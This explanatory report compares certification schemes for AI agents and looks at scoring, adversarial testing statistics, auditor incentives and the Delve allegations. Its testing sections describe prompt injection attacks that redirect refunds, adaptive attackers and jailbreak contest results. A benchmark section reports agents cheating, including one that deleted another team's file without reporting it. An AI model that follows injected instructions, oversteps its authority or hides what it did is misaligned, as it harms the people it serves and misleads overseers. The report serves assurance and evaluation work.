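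HITRUST could require a minimum score on the most important controls as well as a minimum average. It would then have to decide which controls are most important, and these would differ between a billing agent and a model that only sorts scanned documents. A vendor could also lose its certificate over a single lapse. Still, a rule that no generative system may pass with a zero for input filtering would be easy to state, and buyers could understand it without knowing the weights.

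### Whether two assessors would agree

Even a well-designed average would mean little if a strict assessor gave 50 where a lenient one gave 100. HITRUST's rubric and its written test procedures for each requirement reduce such differences, but HITRUST also tells assessors to always apply judgement. They have to decide whether a procedure is detailed enough for a qualified person to follow, whether a requirement applies, and whether a vendor has a good reason to give one site more weight than another.

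In the 1990s, researchers ran trials of an international scheme for rating software processes on a four-point scale similar to HITRUST's. Independent assessors generally agreed well on their ratings, but they had usually heard the same interviews and read the same documents before rating the organisation separately. Two firms that assess the billing agent's vendor at different times would choose their own samples and ask their own questions, which gives them more ways to disagree.

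HITRUST replies that it reviews every assessment centrally before it issues a certificate, so scores from different firms should be comparable. Software first flags inconsistencies, such as when a vendor says in one answer that a service does not exist but receives marks for it in another. A HITRUST analyst then repeats a sample of the assessor's work, using the evidence in the file. The analyst also samples the AI requirements separately, and reviews every corrective action plan and every claim that a requirement does not apply.

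If the problems seem widespread, HITRUST starts a longer review in which the assessor has two rounds to justify the scores. The assessor may not run new tests or introduce evidence that nobody examined during the original assessment. If HITRUST is still not satisfied, it issues no report unless the vendor wins an appeal, lowers its scores, strengthens the original evidence, or repeats the assessment.

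HITRUST's review of each assessment before certification is a good answer to the worry about lenient assessors. HITRUST sees every firm's work and can compare the firms, so one that often gave 100 on weak evidence would risk discovery. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier has no equivalent reviewer who looks at each audit file before the certificate is issued.

But according to HITRUST's handbook, the review determines only whether the assessor's testing supports the scores, not whether the vendor's environment deserves a certificate. The analyst works from screenshots, logs and policies, and does not attack the agent. If the assessor recorded the filter's settings and one blocked message, the analyst can confirm that this was enough for full marks under the rules. Two vendors with full marks would then have comparable evidence, even though one filter might stop 70 per cent of attacks and the other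 99 per cent.

### A questionnaire that software scores

The Cloud Security Alliance automates some of the scoring in STAR for AI. At Level 1, a provider answers a questionnaire based on the AI Controls Matrix and publishes its answers in the Alliance's public registry. The provider can also submit them to Valid-AI-ted, a service that uses a language model to score the answers against the Alliance's criteria.

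The software evaluates the provider's written answers and can flag any that are vague, skip part of the question or describe something other than the control. This is useful to buyers, who would otherwise have to read hundreds of answers of uneven quality. But the software does not inspect the agent, its settings or its logs, so a clear and complete answer can score well even if it is untrue.

For example, the matrix's control on remediation requires a corrective action plan for problems that audits find, with regular progress reports. A vendor could write an excellent paragraph about how it ranks problems, assigns them to staff and confirms the repairs, and the software would check only that paragraph. A human auditor following the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines would trace actual findings through each of these steps. If the auditor picked last year's finding about the refund tool,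 they might learn that nobody had ever fixed it.

Level 2 combines a Valid-AI-ted score with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so an outside auditor examines the vendor. The auditor may find evidence that contradicts a questionnaire answer, but an ISO/IEC 42001 audit is not meant to check each answer. A buyer should not assume that the certificate confirms the score, or that the score reflects how the agent behaves.

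In 2026 the Alliance added an attestation route for accountants. Its older programme for cloud services has a similar one, in which an accountant adds the Alliance's controls to a SOC 2 examination. Attestation appeals to buyers because the accountant has to examine evidence for the controls instead of grading a description of them. The amount of evidence depends on whether the report is Type 1 or Type 2.

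### When a scale for improvement becomes a pass mark

OWASP, the foundation whose lists of threats HITRUST drew on, published an AI Maturity Assessment in 2025. It builds on OWASP's older maturity model for software security and covers areas such as governance, data management, privacy, design and operations. An organisation scores its own current practices, decides which level it needs in each area, and plans how to reach it. OWASP does not issue a certificate for the result.

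In this setting, a low score is useful. A team that gives itself the lowest level for testing has a good argument for a bigger testing budget and gains nothing by inflating its score. It can also decide that a low level is good enough in an area that hardly matters to its product. Most objections to averages are weaker here because the team sees each score separately and knows the reasons for it.

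Once a customer's contract depends on the score, a vendor that assesses itself has reason to interpret every doubtful case in its own favour and to stop improving when it reaches the threshold. An outside assessor can limit the exaggeration, but the vendor still decides which improvements to make first, and it will tend to choose those that raise the score most easily.

Suppose the billing agent's vendor is preparing for an ai2 and averages 60 across the 44 AI requirements, two points short of the threshold. It could spend several months improving its prompt filter to stop 95 per cent of attacks instead of 70, but this wouldn't raise the score because the filter already has full marks for implementation. The vendor could instead write procedures for five requirements that have none. Each procedure is worth 20 points on its requirement, so all five would raise the average by 100 ÷ 44, or about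 2.3 points, to 62.3. An employee could probably write them in a week, and the vendor would reach the threshold without making the agent any harder to attack.

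## How adversarial testing is used to certify AI agents

Adversarial testing measures how well a system resists deliberate attempts to make it break its rules. AIUC tests agents this way before it issues an AIUC-1 certificate, so a week spent writing procedures could raise a vendor's HITRUST score but would help less with AIUC-1. According to the audit firm Sensiba, AIUC-1 is the only certification for agents that requires both adversarial testing and an auditor's review of production code, settings and logs.

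### Who does what

The process has seven steps. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the first five, and AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, its July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, covers the last two, the certificate and the retests.

| Step | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Choose the agent and work out which requirements apply to it | The vendor, under AIUC's scoping rules |
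| Gap assessment | Compare the vendor's policies, safeguards and test procedures with the requirements | AIUC, with the vendor |
| Remediation | Write missing policies and add missing safeguards | The vendor, with AIUC's help |
| Technical tests | Attack the agent | AIUC |
| Audit | Examine the evidence and decide whether the vendor conforms | An audit firm that AIUC has accredited |
| Certificate | Review the assessment materials and issue the certificate | AIUC |
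| Retests | Attack the agent again, at least every three months | AIUC |

Schellman says most organisations finish in four to eight weeks. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by Fin, which makes a customer-service agent, estimates up to ten weeks.

A vendor with several agents typically starts with the riskiest, such as one that can send money. BlackLine, which sells software to corporate finance departments, announced its certificate in November 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). One certification can cover several products. The automation company UiPath had three products assessed together in March 2026, according to stateofai.pages.dev.

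AIUC tests the agent only after helping the vendor fix the gaps. Customers benefit if that help makes the agent more secure. But a vendor that learned which attacks to expect while fixing the gaps could tune its agent to resist those, and the test result would then overstate how well the agent resists other attacks.

BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the audit firm's role as an audit of operational controls, which covers governance, policies and processes. The firm doesn't carry out attacks, so any evidence that the billing agent's filter stops them has to come from the technical tests.

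### Requirements that need a test and requirements that need a document

The July 2026 text of AIUC-1 has five requirements that each require a vendor to appoint outside experts to test its agent at least every three months. The tests cover harmful outputs, answers outside the agent's purpose, other high-risk outputs defined by the vendor, hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and tool calls. The tool call tests matter most for the billing agent because it sends refunds through tool calls.

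A vendor can meet some of the other requirements with paperwork.

| Requirement | What the text demands | Evidence that could satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| C010, harmful outputs | Outside experts, every three months | An outside test report |
| D002, hallucinations | Outside experts, every three months | An outside test report |
| D004, tool calls | Outside experts, every three months | An outside test report |
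| C002, testing before deployment | Internal tests and a sign-off | The vendor's own results |
| E001, security breaches | A documented failure plan | A written plan |
| F001, misuse for cyberattacks | "Implement or document guardrails" | The model developer's test results |
| F002, catastrophic misuse | "Implement or document guardrails" | The model developer's test results |

F002 concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under both F requirements, the only "should" control is test results from the underlying model's developer. A billing company that rents its model could file the developer's safety report without running any tests of its own.

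This division of labour is often sensible, because the developer has specialists who can judge whether a model's answer would help somebody make a nerve agent, and the billing company has none. The developer's results are weaker evidence if the vendor has since trained the model further, because that can weaken its refusals.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society groups, where documents alone can sometimes satisfy a requirement. The July text supports this advice for the society group (F001 and F002). The safety group is stronger because three of its twelve requirements call for outside tests.

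B001, the requirement on prompt injection, is unclear about who must do the testing. Its title is "Third-party testing of adversarial robustness", but its text only requires the vendor to run a testing programme, at least quarterly, and doesn't mention a third party. AIUC's submission is also inconsistent. One entry lists B001 separately from the "external tests", and another includes it under external evaluation of the deployed system. According to Schellman, AIUC does test agents for prompt injection in practice, so the billing agent would face such attacks. The hospital should still find out who ran the tests, because a vendor's own team could have produced the records that B001 describes.

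### A refund agent, from risk to decision

AIUC gave a hypothetical example to the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial regulators from many countries. The example follows one risk from its description to the decision whether to use the agent. The last column below applies it to the billing agent, with invented details.

| Part | AIUC's example | The billing agent |
|---|---|---|
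| Risk | An unauthorised refund, or a call to the wrong payment tool | A patient's message makes the agent refund somebody else's account |
| Control objective | Approved tools only, within the agent's authority and limits | Refunds of up to $100, and only to the account that paid |
| Configuration evidence | Tool authorisation settings, transaction limits, tool-call records, and human approval if the vendor has chosen it | The $100 cap, a list of two permitted tools, and the logs |
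| Independent test | Attempts at unauthorised actions, restricted data and decisions outside the agent's scope | 200 attempts to exceed the cap and 200 to redirect a refund |
| Decision | Acceptance criteria, findings, fixes, retest, remaining risk, conditions and a monitoring threshold | The hospital approves, restricts or rejects the agent |

Suppose all 200 attempts to exceed the cap fail, but six of the 200 attempts to redirect a refund succeed. The vendor adds a software check that compares each refund's destination with the account that made the payment. The tester repeats the 200 redirection attempts, and none succeeds.

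The tests add little for the cap, because an auditor can confirm it by trying one larger refund. Before the fix, however, preventing redirected refunds depended on the model's judgement, and only attacks could reveal the 3 per cent success rate. Software now makes that decision, as it does for the cap, so the hospital can trust the clean retest more than 200 attempts alone would justify.

The tester also needs a reliable way to tell whether an attack succeeded. The billing agent might reply "I can't refund that account" after it has already sent the money, but the payment log would show the transfer. AIUC recommends relying on records of the agent's actions, such as tool calls with their parameters and results, and treating the model's own description of its reasoning as unverified. A model's displayed reasoning may differ from the steps it actually took.

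In AIUC's example, the financial institution, not the assessor, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The hospital would have the same choice, and might insist on daily reviews of refunds for the first month or suspend the agent after a second redirected payment. But AIUC was advising regulators on what a good record should contain. AIUC-1 doesn't require a vendor to give its customers such a record, so the hospital would have to ask for it.

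### What counts as a pass

The July text sets no maximum share of attacks that may succeed. Its only performance figure is a 10 per cent change on the vendor's evaluations, given as an example of a change big enough to need formal approval. Vendors write their own list of risks, with severity levels that suit their "organizational context and risk tolerance".

Even the five requirements for outside testing are mostly about carrying out the tests. Under D004, the vendor should choose qualified assessors, have them test tool calls every quarter, and keep a record of results and fixes. A vendor could meet the literal wording with an agent that failed against six of 200 attacks, as long as it tracked the repairs. An auditor might object under D003, which requires safeguards to "prevent" unauthorised actions, but would have to judge how many failures that allows. AIUC also reviews the results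 before it issues the certificate, and may well refuse an agent that does badly.

*What is the AIUC-1 standard?*, a guide from the vendor Fini, describes the behavioural controls as measured in pass rates. Pass rates suit such tests, but a buyer needs to know both the rate an agent must reach and the rate it achieved.

Buyers are unlikely to find an agent's test results on a public page. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added AIUC-1 to its public registry so that enterprises could identify certified providers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*, a company that makes sales-coaching software, describes certification as involving quarterly red teaming and annual reviews of controls. That description doesn't show whether an agent stopped every attack or only most of them.

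AIUC-1 discourages vendors from publishing their test results. B001 has them restrict access to their testing records, and under B003 they should limit the release of technical details, including performance metrics. This is sensible because a published list of successful attacks would help the next attacker, though a percentage alone would help much less.

Only approximate test counts are public. Schellman mentions "thousands of adversarial scenarios". The figure for UiPath was more than 2,000 risk scenarios across the three products, according to stateofai.pages.dev.

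### What a run of clean tests can prove

Thousands of tests without a failure would be impressive, but they still leave room for some successful attacks. Suppose an agent gives way to a fraction p of the attacks that a tester might send. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. As p rises, a clean result becomes less likely. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

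(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If an agent's true failure rate were above 3/n, fewer than one in twenty test runs of length n would have no failures.

With 5,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 ÷ 5,000, or 0.06 per cent. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the tests cannot exclude 0.06 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 45 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9994¹⁰⁰⁰).

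| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Over 99.9% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 45% |
| 50,000 | 0.006% | 6% |

The total number of tests can be misleading if they cover different products and risks. If UiPath's 2,000 scenarios were split evenly among its three products, each product would have had about 667. Even if the products passed every test, the bound for each would be 0.45 per cent. If each product's scenarios were also split evenly among five kinds of failure, the bound for each kind would be 2.25 per cent. The actual scenarios may have been distributed differently, and the tester may have run each one many times. A buyer should ask how many attempts tested for the failure it fears most.

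Many test sets also contain near-copies. A tester can produce 5,000 messages by having a language model reword 50 attack ideas 100 times each. If the billing agent resists an idea in one wording, it will probably resist most of the others too. In the extreme case, where all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the 5,000 messages are equivalent to only 50 tests, and the upper bound is about 6 per cent.

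A retest after repairs has a similar weakness. Suppose three of 5,000 attacks succeed, the vendor changes the agent's instructions to block those three, and the tester runs the same 5,000 again without a failure. The second run confirms the repairs, but it doesn't count as 5,000 fresh tests because the vendor has adjusted the agent to those attacks. For the rule of three to apply, the tester would need attacks that the vendor had not seen.

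### Attackers who learn from failure

The calculation also assumes that the thousandth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. But a real attacker uses the agent's replies to improve the next attempt. If the billing agent replies that it can refund only duplicate payments, the attacker's next message will claim a duplicate payment. If the agent then requires a receipt number, the attacker will supply one. The attempts are therefore not independent, and the chance of success rises with each one.

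A successful attack can also be used again. At a failure rate of 0.06 per cent, 1,000 independent attempts would produce 0.6 false refunds on average, or $60 at $100 each. Suppose instead that on the 300th attempt an attacker finds a message that works half the time, and sends it 700 more times. The hospital would lose about $35,000 unless it noticed the attacks. The attacker could then try the same message at every other hospital that uses the agent.

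In research from 2025 and 2026, defences that stopped nearly every attack in a fixed set often did much worse when skilled people, or software that improved its attacks step by step, tried to beat them. Some testers have changed their methods in response. For instance, *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents an adaptive method based on a study of 14 models. Indirect prompt injection hides the attacker's instructions in material that the agent retrieves, such as a document or a support ticket.

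A public contest in November 2026 suggests how widely attackers' results vary. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to AI models and broke them 157,308 times, or in 2.8 per cent of attempts. Only 1,179 of the participants, about a quarter, broke a model at all, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Some of the others may have sent a few messages and given up, so skill may not explain the whole difference. But an average over all participants is a poor guide to what the best of them could do to the billing agent.

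New attacks can also succeed where old ones have failed. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach*, a set of tests based on office tasks and real-world attacks, is the only known benchmark to have succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services and has reason to advertise this. Still, a company that had relied on the earlier benchmarks would have seen no attacks succeed and might have concluded that the model was safe.

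A certifier could partly address this problem by reporting effort as well as a rate. If the report said that five experienced testers spent 40 hours each and never obtained a false refund, the hospital would know how much skilled effort the agent had withstood, which it can't learn from a count of prompts. The result would depend on who the testers were, so two certifiers might disagree, and skilled people cost far more than automated prompts. For an agent that handles money, this testing seems worth the cost at least once a year.

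### Pass-or-fail certificates and published rates

Gray Swan, an AI security startup, publishes the kind of figures that certificates leave out. Its tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, contains reports on 78 models and results from 17 benchmarks. The company keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in the training data for new models.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

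| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

If a certifier set the pass mark at a 10 per cent cheating rate, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon would both pass, although Neon cheats ten times as often as Astra. Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 3.8 Flash would both fail, despite an even bigger gap between them. A vendor choosing a model for a billing agent would learn much more from the cheating rates than from the pass or fail results.

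A vendor can't simply present a model's rate from a public table as its agent's, because Gray Swan tests models in its own environments, without the billing agent's refund cap, filter and instructions. The instructions alone can make a large difference. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study of 22 models on cybersecurity exercises, found that the models cheated in 33.0 per cent of runs under an ordinary prompt and 8.5 per cent under a strict prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. However, the warnings made four of the models cheat more.

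Cheating also differs from prompt injection because it involves no attacker, so the November contest is a closer guide to attacks. Attacks succeeded in 0.3 per cent of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant model, and in 11.4 per cent against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the least resistant. If the success rate stayed at 0.3 per cent, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Even a vendor that rents the most resistant model in the table therefore needs to limit what the agent can do after an attack succeeds.

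Reporting only a pass still has advantages. Many buyers have no one who can interpret a failure rate, and rates for two agents with different tools may not be comparable. Vendors might also prefer easy tests if customers ranked agents by their scores. A certifier could still issue a pass but also report the failure rate for each kind of attack, with the number of attempts, the date and the agent's version. Vendors could share this confidentially, as they already do with SOC 2 reports. AIUC makes a similar recommendation to financial institutions, whose evidence for high-risk uses might include test methods, acceptance criteria, limitations and results.

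### How a test result ages

A test result, whatever its form, applies only to the version of the agent that the tester attacked. An agent running a new version of the model may resist old attacks better but fail against new ones. A new tool creates a kind of misuse that nobody has tested. For example, if the billing agent gains the ability to send email, an injected message could make it send a patient's records to a stranger, a risk that 5,000 refund tests without a failure would not have covered.

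AIUC's full list of changes that should lead to a new assessment has ten groups. The examples are invented.

| Change to | Example for the billing agent |
|---|---|
| The model, its version, provider, further training or safety settings | The supplier replaces the model |
| Instructions, policies, routing, retrieval sources or guardrails | The vendor rewrites the rule on duplicate payments |
| Data sources, data rights, sensitivity or the mix of live data | The agent starts to read insurers' letters |
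| Tools, connected systems, ability to run code or outside communications | The agent can now send email |
| Identities, credentials, permissions, transaction authority or approval thresholds | The refund cap rises from $100 to $500 |
| Memory, autonomy, planning, delegation or work with other agents | The agent remembers earlier conversations |
| Monitoring, logging, incident response, recovery or human oversight | Staff stop reviewing refunds every day |
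| Hosting, environment, supply chain or a critical supplier | The vendor moves to another cloud provider |
| Scale, place, customers, business line, critical status or intended use | Twenty more hospitals adopt the agent |
| Threats, incidents, performance or newly found capabilities | Someone publishes a new injection technique |

AIUC generally prefers a targeted reassessment if the organisation can show which parts of the system the change did not affect. Raising an agent's refund cap, for example, would call for new tests of payments but give little reason to repeat the tests for offensive language. The effects of changing the model are harder to isolate because nearly everything the agent does depends on it.

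AIUC-1's requirements are less demanding than this advice. Under E004, a vendor must document which changes need formal approval. The listed changes are the choice of model, material changes to the main instructions, added or removed guardrails, and changes to how people use the product. New tools and wider permissions are not on that list, though a vendor could include them under "other changes" that affect performance. C002 requires the vendor to test such changes internally before deployment, assess the problems it finds and obtain a sign-off.

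The vendor must act when it changes the agent, but the July requirements don't make it notify AIUC or wait for an outside test. AIUC has separate rules for recertification, and the hospital should ask whether they require either step. If they don't, customers could use a new version for almost three months before an outside tester attacked it.

That gap can matter. Suppose attackers make 125 attempts in a quarter, and each has a 0.06 per cent chance of succeeding against the old version. The chance of at least one success is about 7 per cent. If a new model raises the success rate per attempt to 2 per cent, that chance rises to 92 per cent. The quarterly retest might then catch the problem, but probably only after patients had noticed that their refunds were misdirected.

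### How long each document lasts

AIUC-1 still has the shortest interval between outside checks of the main schemes.

| Document | Valid for | Outside checks in between | After a significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Three years | Surveillance audit each year | The vendor repeats its own risk assessment |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | No expiry date; covers a past period, usually three to twelve months | None | Nothing until the next examination |
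| HITRUST ai1 | One year | None | The vendor must tell HITRUST |
| HITRUST ai2 | Two years | Interim assessment after one year | The vendor must tell HITRUST |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Twelve months | Technical tests at least every three months | The vendor tests and approves the change itself |

ISO/IEC 42001 surveillance audits check whether a vendor still manages its risks properly, which changes more slowly than an agent's behaviour. *Module 5* of startiso.pages.dev's unofficial course on the standard puts the two audits at 9 to 12 and 21 to 24 months after certification. A year between audits is reasonable for a management system, but a billing agent might have run on four different models in that time.

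HITRUST's requirement to report changes is the clearest, but telling the scheme owner about a change does not by itself lead to a new attack test. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* take a third approach, in which an auditor confirms that the yearly independent audits include any material changes. A change may therefore go months before anyone outside the company reviews it.

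Certifiers of other products can be stricter. UL, an American product-safety company, issues certificates that last three years but can suspend one without notice if the product changes, according to AI CERTs. Applying this rule literally to agents would be impractical because vendors adjust instructions and filters every week, sometimes to fix security problems. Vendors might postpone those fixes if each one put their certificate at risk.

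A workable rule would separate routine repairs from changes that give the agent a new model, a new tool or more authority. The vendor could make repairs immediately and report them at the next quarterly test, but would need a new outside test before releasing the larger changes to customers. Until a scheme adopts a rule like this, the hospital can put it in the contract, along with a right to see the test results and to keep the old version running until it has seen them.

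## Who pays the auditor and who checks the auditor's work

The hospital's contract can give it the right to see test results, but in all five main schemes the vendor pays for any outside assessment and usually chooses the auditor.

Suppose an accounting firm quotes the billing agent's vendor $60,000 and four months for a SOC 2 examination, and says it will examine the refund controls closely. A second firm quotes $12,000 and three weeks. The vendor expects a clean opinion from either. If the hospital's purchasing office checks only that a report exists, the vendor has little reason to hire the first firm, and a firm that reports many exceptions may lose the client next year. Standards can fall this way without anybody lying, because an auditor under pressure can accept a manager's explanation instead of repeating the work, or settle for a smaller sample.

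Some vendors want a strict auditor because they want to learn about weaknesses before an attacker finds them. But the hospital can't easily tell these vendors from the others. In AI, the auditor may also have other ties to the industry. BSI counts hundreds of British firms that offer AI assurance services and notes that AI developers provide many of these services.

### The comparison with credit ratings

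Zeltser calls credit ratings the closest precedent for AIUC-1, and the comparison extends to the other schemes. Until the 1970s, investors paid the agencies that rated bonds, but the agencies then began to charge the companies that issued them. By the 2000s, a bank selling mortgage securities could show them to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. According to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's gave its top rating to many mortgage securities in 2006, and 83 per cent of them later lost it.

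SOC 2 audits closely resemble bond ratings in two ways: the party that wants a good result pays for the assessment, and buyers use the result in place of their own analysis. But a few agencies rated most bonds, while many firms can sign a SOC 2 report. A large auditor can therefore afford to lose one client, though a small firm that gets most of its work from a single source of referrals depends on keeping it.

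Mistakes by credit rating agencies were easier to detect than mistakes by security auditors are. Ratings were public, so when borrowers stopped paying, everyone could see which agency had been wrong. SOC 2 reports are confidential, and an AI agent with a weak filter may go years without a serious attack, so a careless auditor can stay in business for a long time. However, regulators had written credit ratings into the rules on what banks and funds could hold, while a hospital is free to ignore a security certificate.

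It isn't possible to tell from the crisis how much of the damage came from who paid the rating agencies. The agencies also relied on models that badly underestimated how far house prices could fall, and they might have made that mistake no matter who paid them. Separating the effect of who paid from the effect of the faulty models requires an experiment.

### The Gujarat trial

The best study concerns pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state requires plants that could pollute heavily to have a yearly environmental audit, and the plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial of a new system, run with the state's regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of the 473 plants to the new system and left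 the other 240 under the old one.

The new system differed in four ways. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent engineers did back-checks, returning to a random sample of plants soon after the audit to measure the same pollutants again. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

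Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, where an auditor would put an invented figure. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some firms worked under both systems at once and became more truthful only where the rules had changed, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

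The plants under the new system then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. In 2015 the regulator added random assignment to its rules.

The trial is strong evidence that auditors respond to who hires and pays them. It can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the plants got them all together. A truthful report also had consequences in the trial because the regulator could fine or close a plant, whereas a SOC 2 exception has consequences only if a customer reads it and objects.

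Pollution is also easier to measure again than most of what a security auditor examines. Two competent engineers at the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two accountants may reasonably disagree about whether a risk assessment was adequate. Attack tests, however, would suit back-checks well. Suppose one tester reports that none of 200 attacks on the billing agent succeeded, and a second tester succeeds with 12 of 200 attacks of the same kind on the same version. If the agent was equally vulnerable in both tests, all 12 successes would fall in the second set by chance only about once in 5,000 cases. The scheme owner would have good reason to ask for the first tester's records.

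### "Fast and easy" SOC 2 reports

In February 2026 the Journal of Accountancy, the accounting profession's own magazine, warned that competition was lowering the quality of SOC 2 work. *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* describes dozens of companies that sell software to help vendors prepare for SOC 2 examinations. The software connects to a vendor's systems and collects evidence automatically. The accountants in the article welcome the automation but object to how these companies sell it. Some promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours, although accountants never use that word in a SOC 2 examination.

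Most of the software companies can't sign a report, because they are not accounting firms. Some refer customers to networks of accountants, which are often small firms and sometimes have operations overseas. The marketing for these referrals sometimes mentions thousands of reports a year. A buyer can check such a figure by calculating the time available for each report. If ten examiners produce 1,000 reports in 230 working days, each report gets 2.3 days of one person's time, which is hardly enough to read the vendor's policies and sample a year of logs.

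Referrals also give the accountant a second party to please. An accountant who is strict with one vendor could lose that vendor's business and every future customer the software company would have referred. The Journal of Accountancy adds that a platform's promises of favourable results could call the accountant's independence into question. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, says the profession's code of conduct can make accountants liable for false claims that others make on their behalf.

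The critics in the article work for established firms that are losing business to cheaper rivals, and Linton acknowledges "intense fee pressures". The software companies reply that they have made SOC 2 more efficient and opened it to more companies. Both sides can be right, since a small vendor that couldn't have afforded a $60,000 examination may be better off with a cheap one, as long as the accountant actually does the work.

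The AICPA checks auditors' work mainly through peer review, in which one accounting firm examines a sample of another's finished work, normally every three years. In May 2026 it sent reviewers an alert warning that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If the timelines look unreasonable or there are other signs of risk, the reviewer may select several examinations, often about five, from different partners at the firm and compare them with each other and with the previous year's reports.

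If a fifth of a firm's examinations are substandard, a reviewer who reads one file at random has a 20 per cent chance of picking a bad one, and a reviewer who reads five has a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one. Reading several files also lets the reviewer compare them and notice, for example, that a risk assessment that looked sensible for a payroll company also appears in the file of a company that makes AI agents.

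If an accountant reuses the same risk assessments, sample sizes and tests without adapting them to each client, the examination does not meet professional standards. The firm may then have to change its quality controls or let an outsider review its completed work. From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to identify upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work, contact the lead reviewers early, and advise them on which files to select and how to assess them. Specialists also re-examine some of the reviewers' conclusions. The AICPA is also considering a quality centre whose membership could show which firms do good work.

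### The allegations against Delve

The problem drew much wider attention in March 2026, when an anonymous writer publicly accused the American startup Delve of faking compliance for its customers (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). Delve sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates.

DeepDelver alleged that Delve produced false evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions for them, and that the audit firms then signed without checking. Delve also allegedly told customers that they complied fully when it had skipped major requirements. DeepDelver further claimed that the auditors Delve presented as American were really Indian firms operating behind US shell companies. Inc. lists identical audit reports for different clients among the accusations.

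Delve disputes the claims and attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the allegations "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance.

Much less is established. An anonymous writer made detailed accusations against Delve, the company denied them, and some customers announced that they were moving to competitors. Even the list of customers is uncertain. Inc. includes the AI company Lovable among those leaving, but Infinity Compliance reports that Lovable says it is not a Delve customer. Both could be true if Lovable had already left. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve has also parted ways with Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed it, but an investor's decision doesn't prove fraud. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver found the accusations specific enough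 to take seriously but said he had not verified them.

Delve's explanation about templates at least suggests a way to test one of the allegations. Accountants word their opinions similarly for every client, so similar opinions mean little. Identical risk assessments and test results for different companies would be much harder to explain, and the AICPA now has its reviewers compare them.

The customers face a risk whatever the outcome. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that companies that relied on a certificate may be liable if it turns out to be flawed. A vendor that bought a cheap report in good faith might have promised hundreds of its own customers something that nobody had checked.

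### How AIUC earns its money

AIUC has a different conflict of interest. It writes AIUC-1, tests the agents, issues the certificates and has an insurance business that depends on them. An accounting firm that examines a vendor for SOC 2 did not write the criteria and does not sell the vendor insurance. The security researcher Zack Korman argues that AIUC's arrangement creates a conflict at every step. AIUC could keep requirements easy to avoid deterring customers, and it could test an agent leniently to keep its vendor as a customer. It also gains from having more certified agents to insure.

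The companies that build the agents pay AIUC a yearly fee. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with AIUC's founders, host Nathan Labenz suggested a price in the five figures, rising to six for large products, and co-founder Rune Kvist called that range broadly correct. Labenz has invested in AIUC, but he did ask how it would avoid the fate of the rating agencies.

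Kvist answered that Moody's had lost trust when its ratings failed but had no direct financial stake in the losses. AIUC would have such a stake through its insurance, because if it passed a weak agent, it would suffer from the resulting claims. According to the company's description in Insurance Journal (2025), safer systems get better terms.

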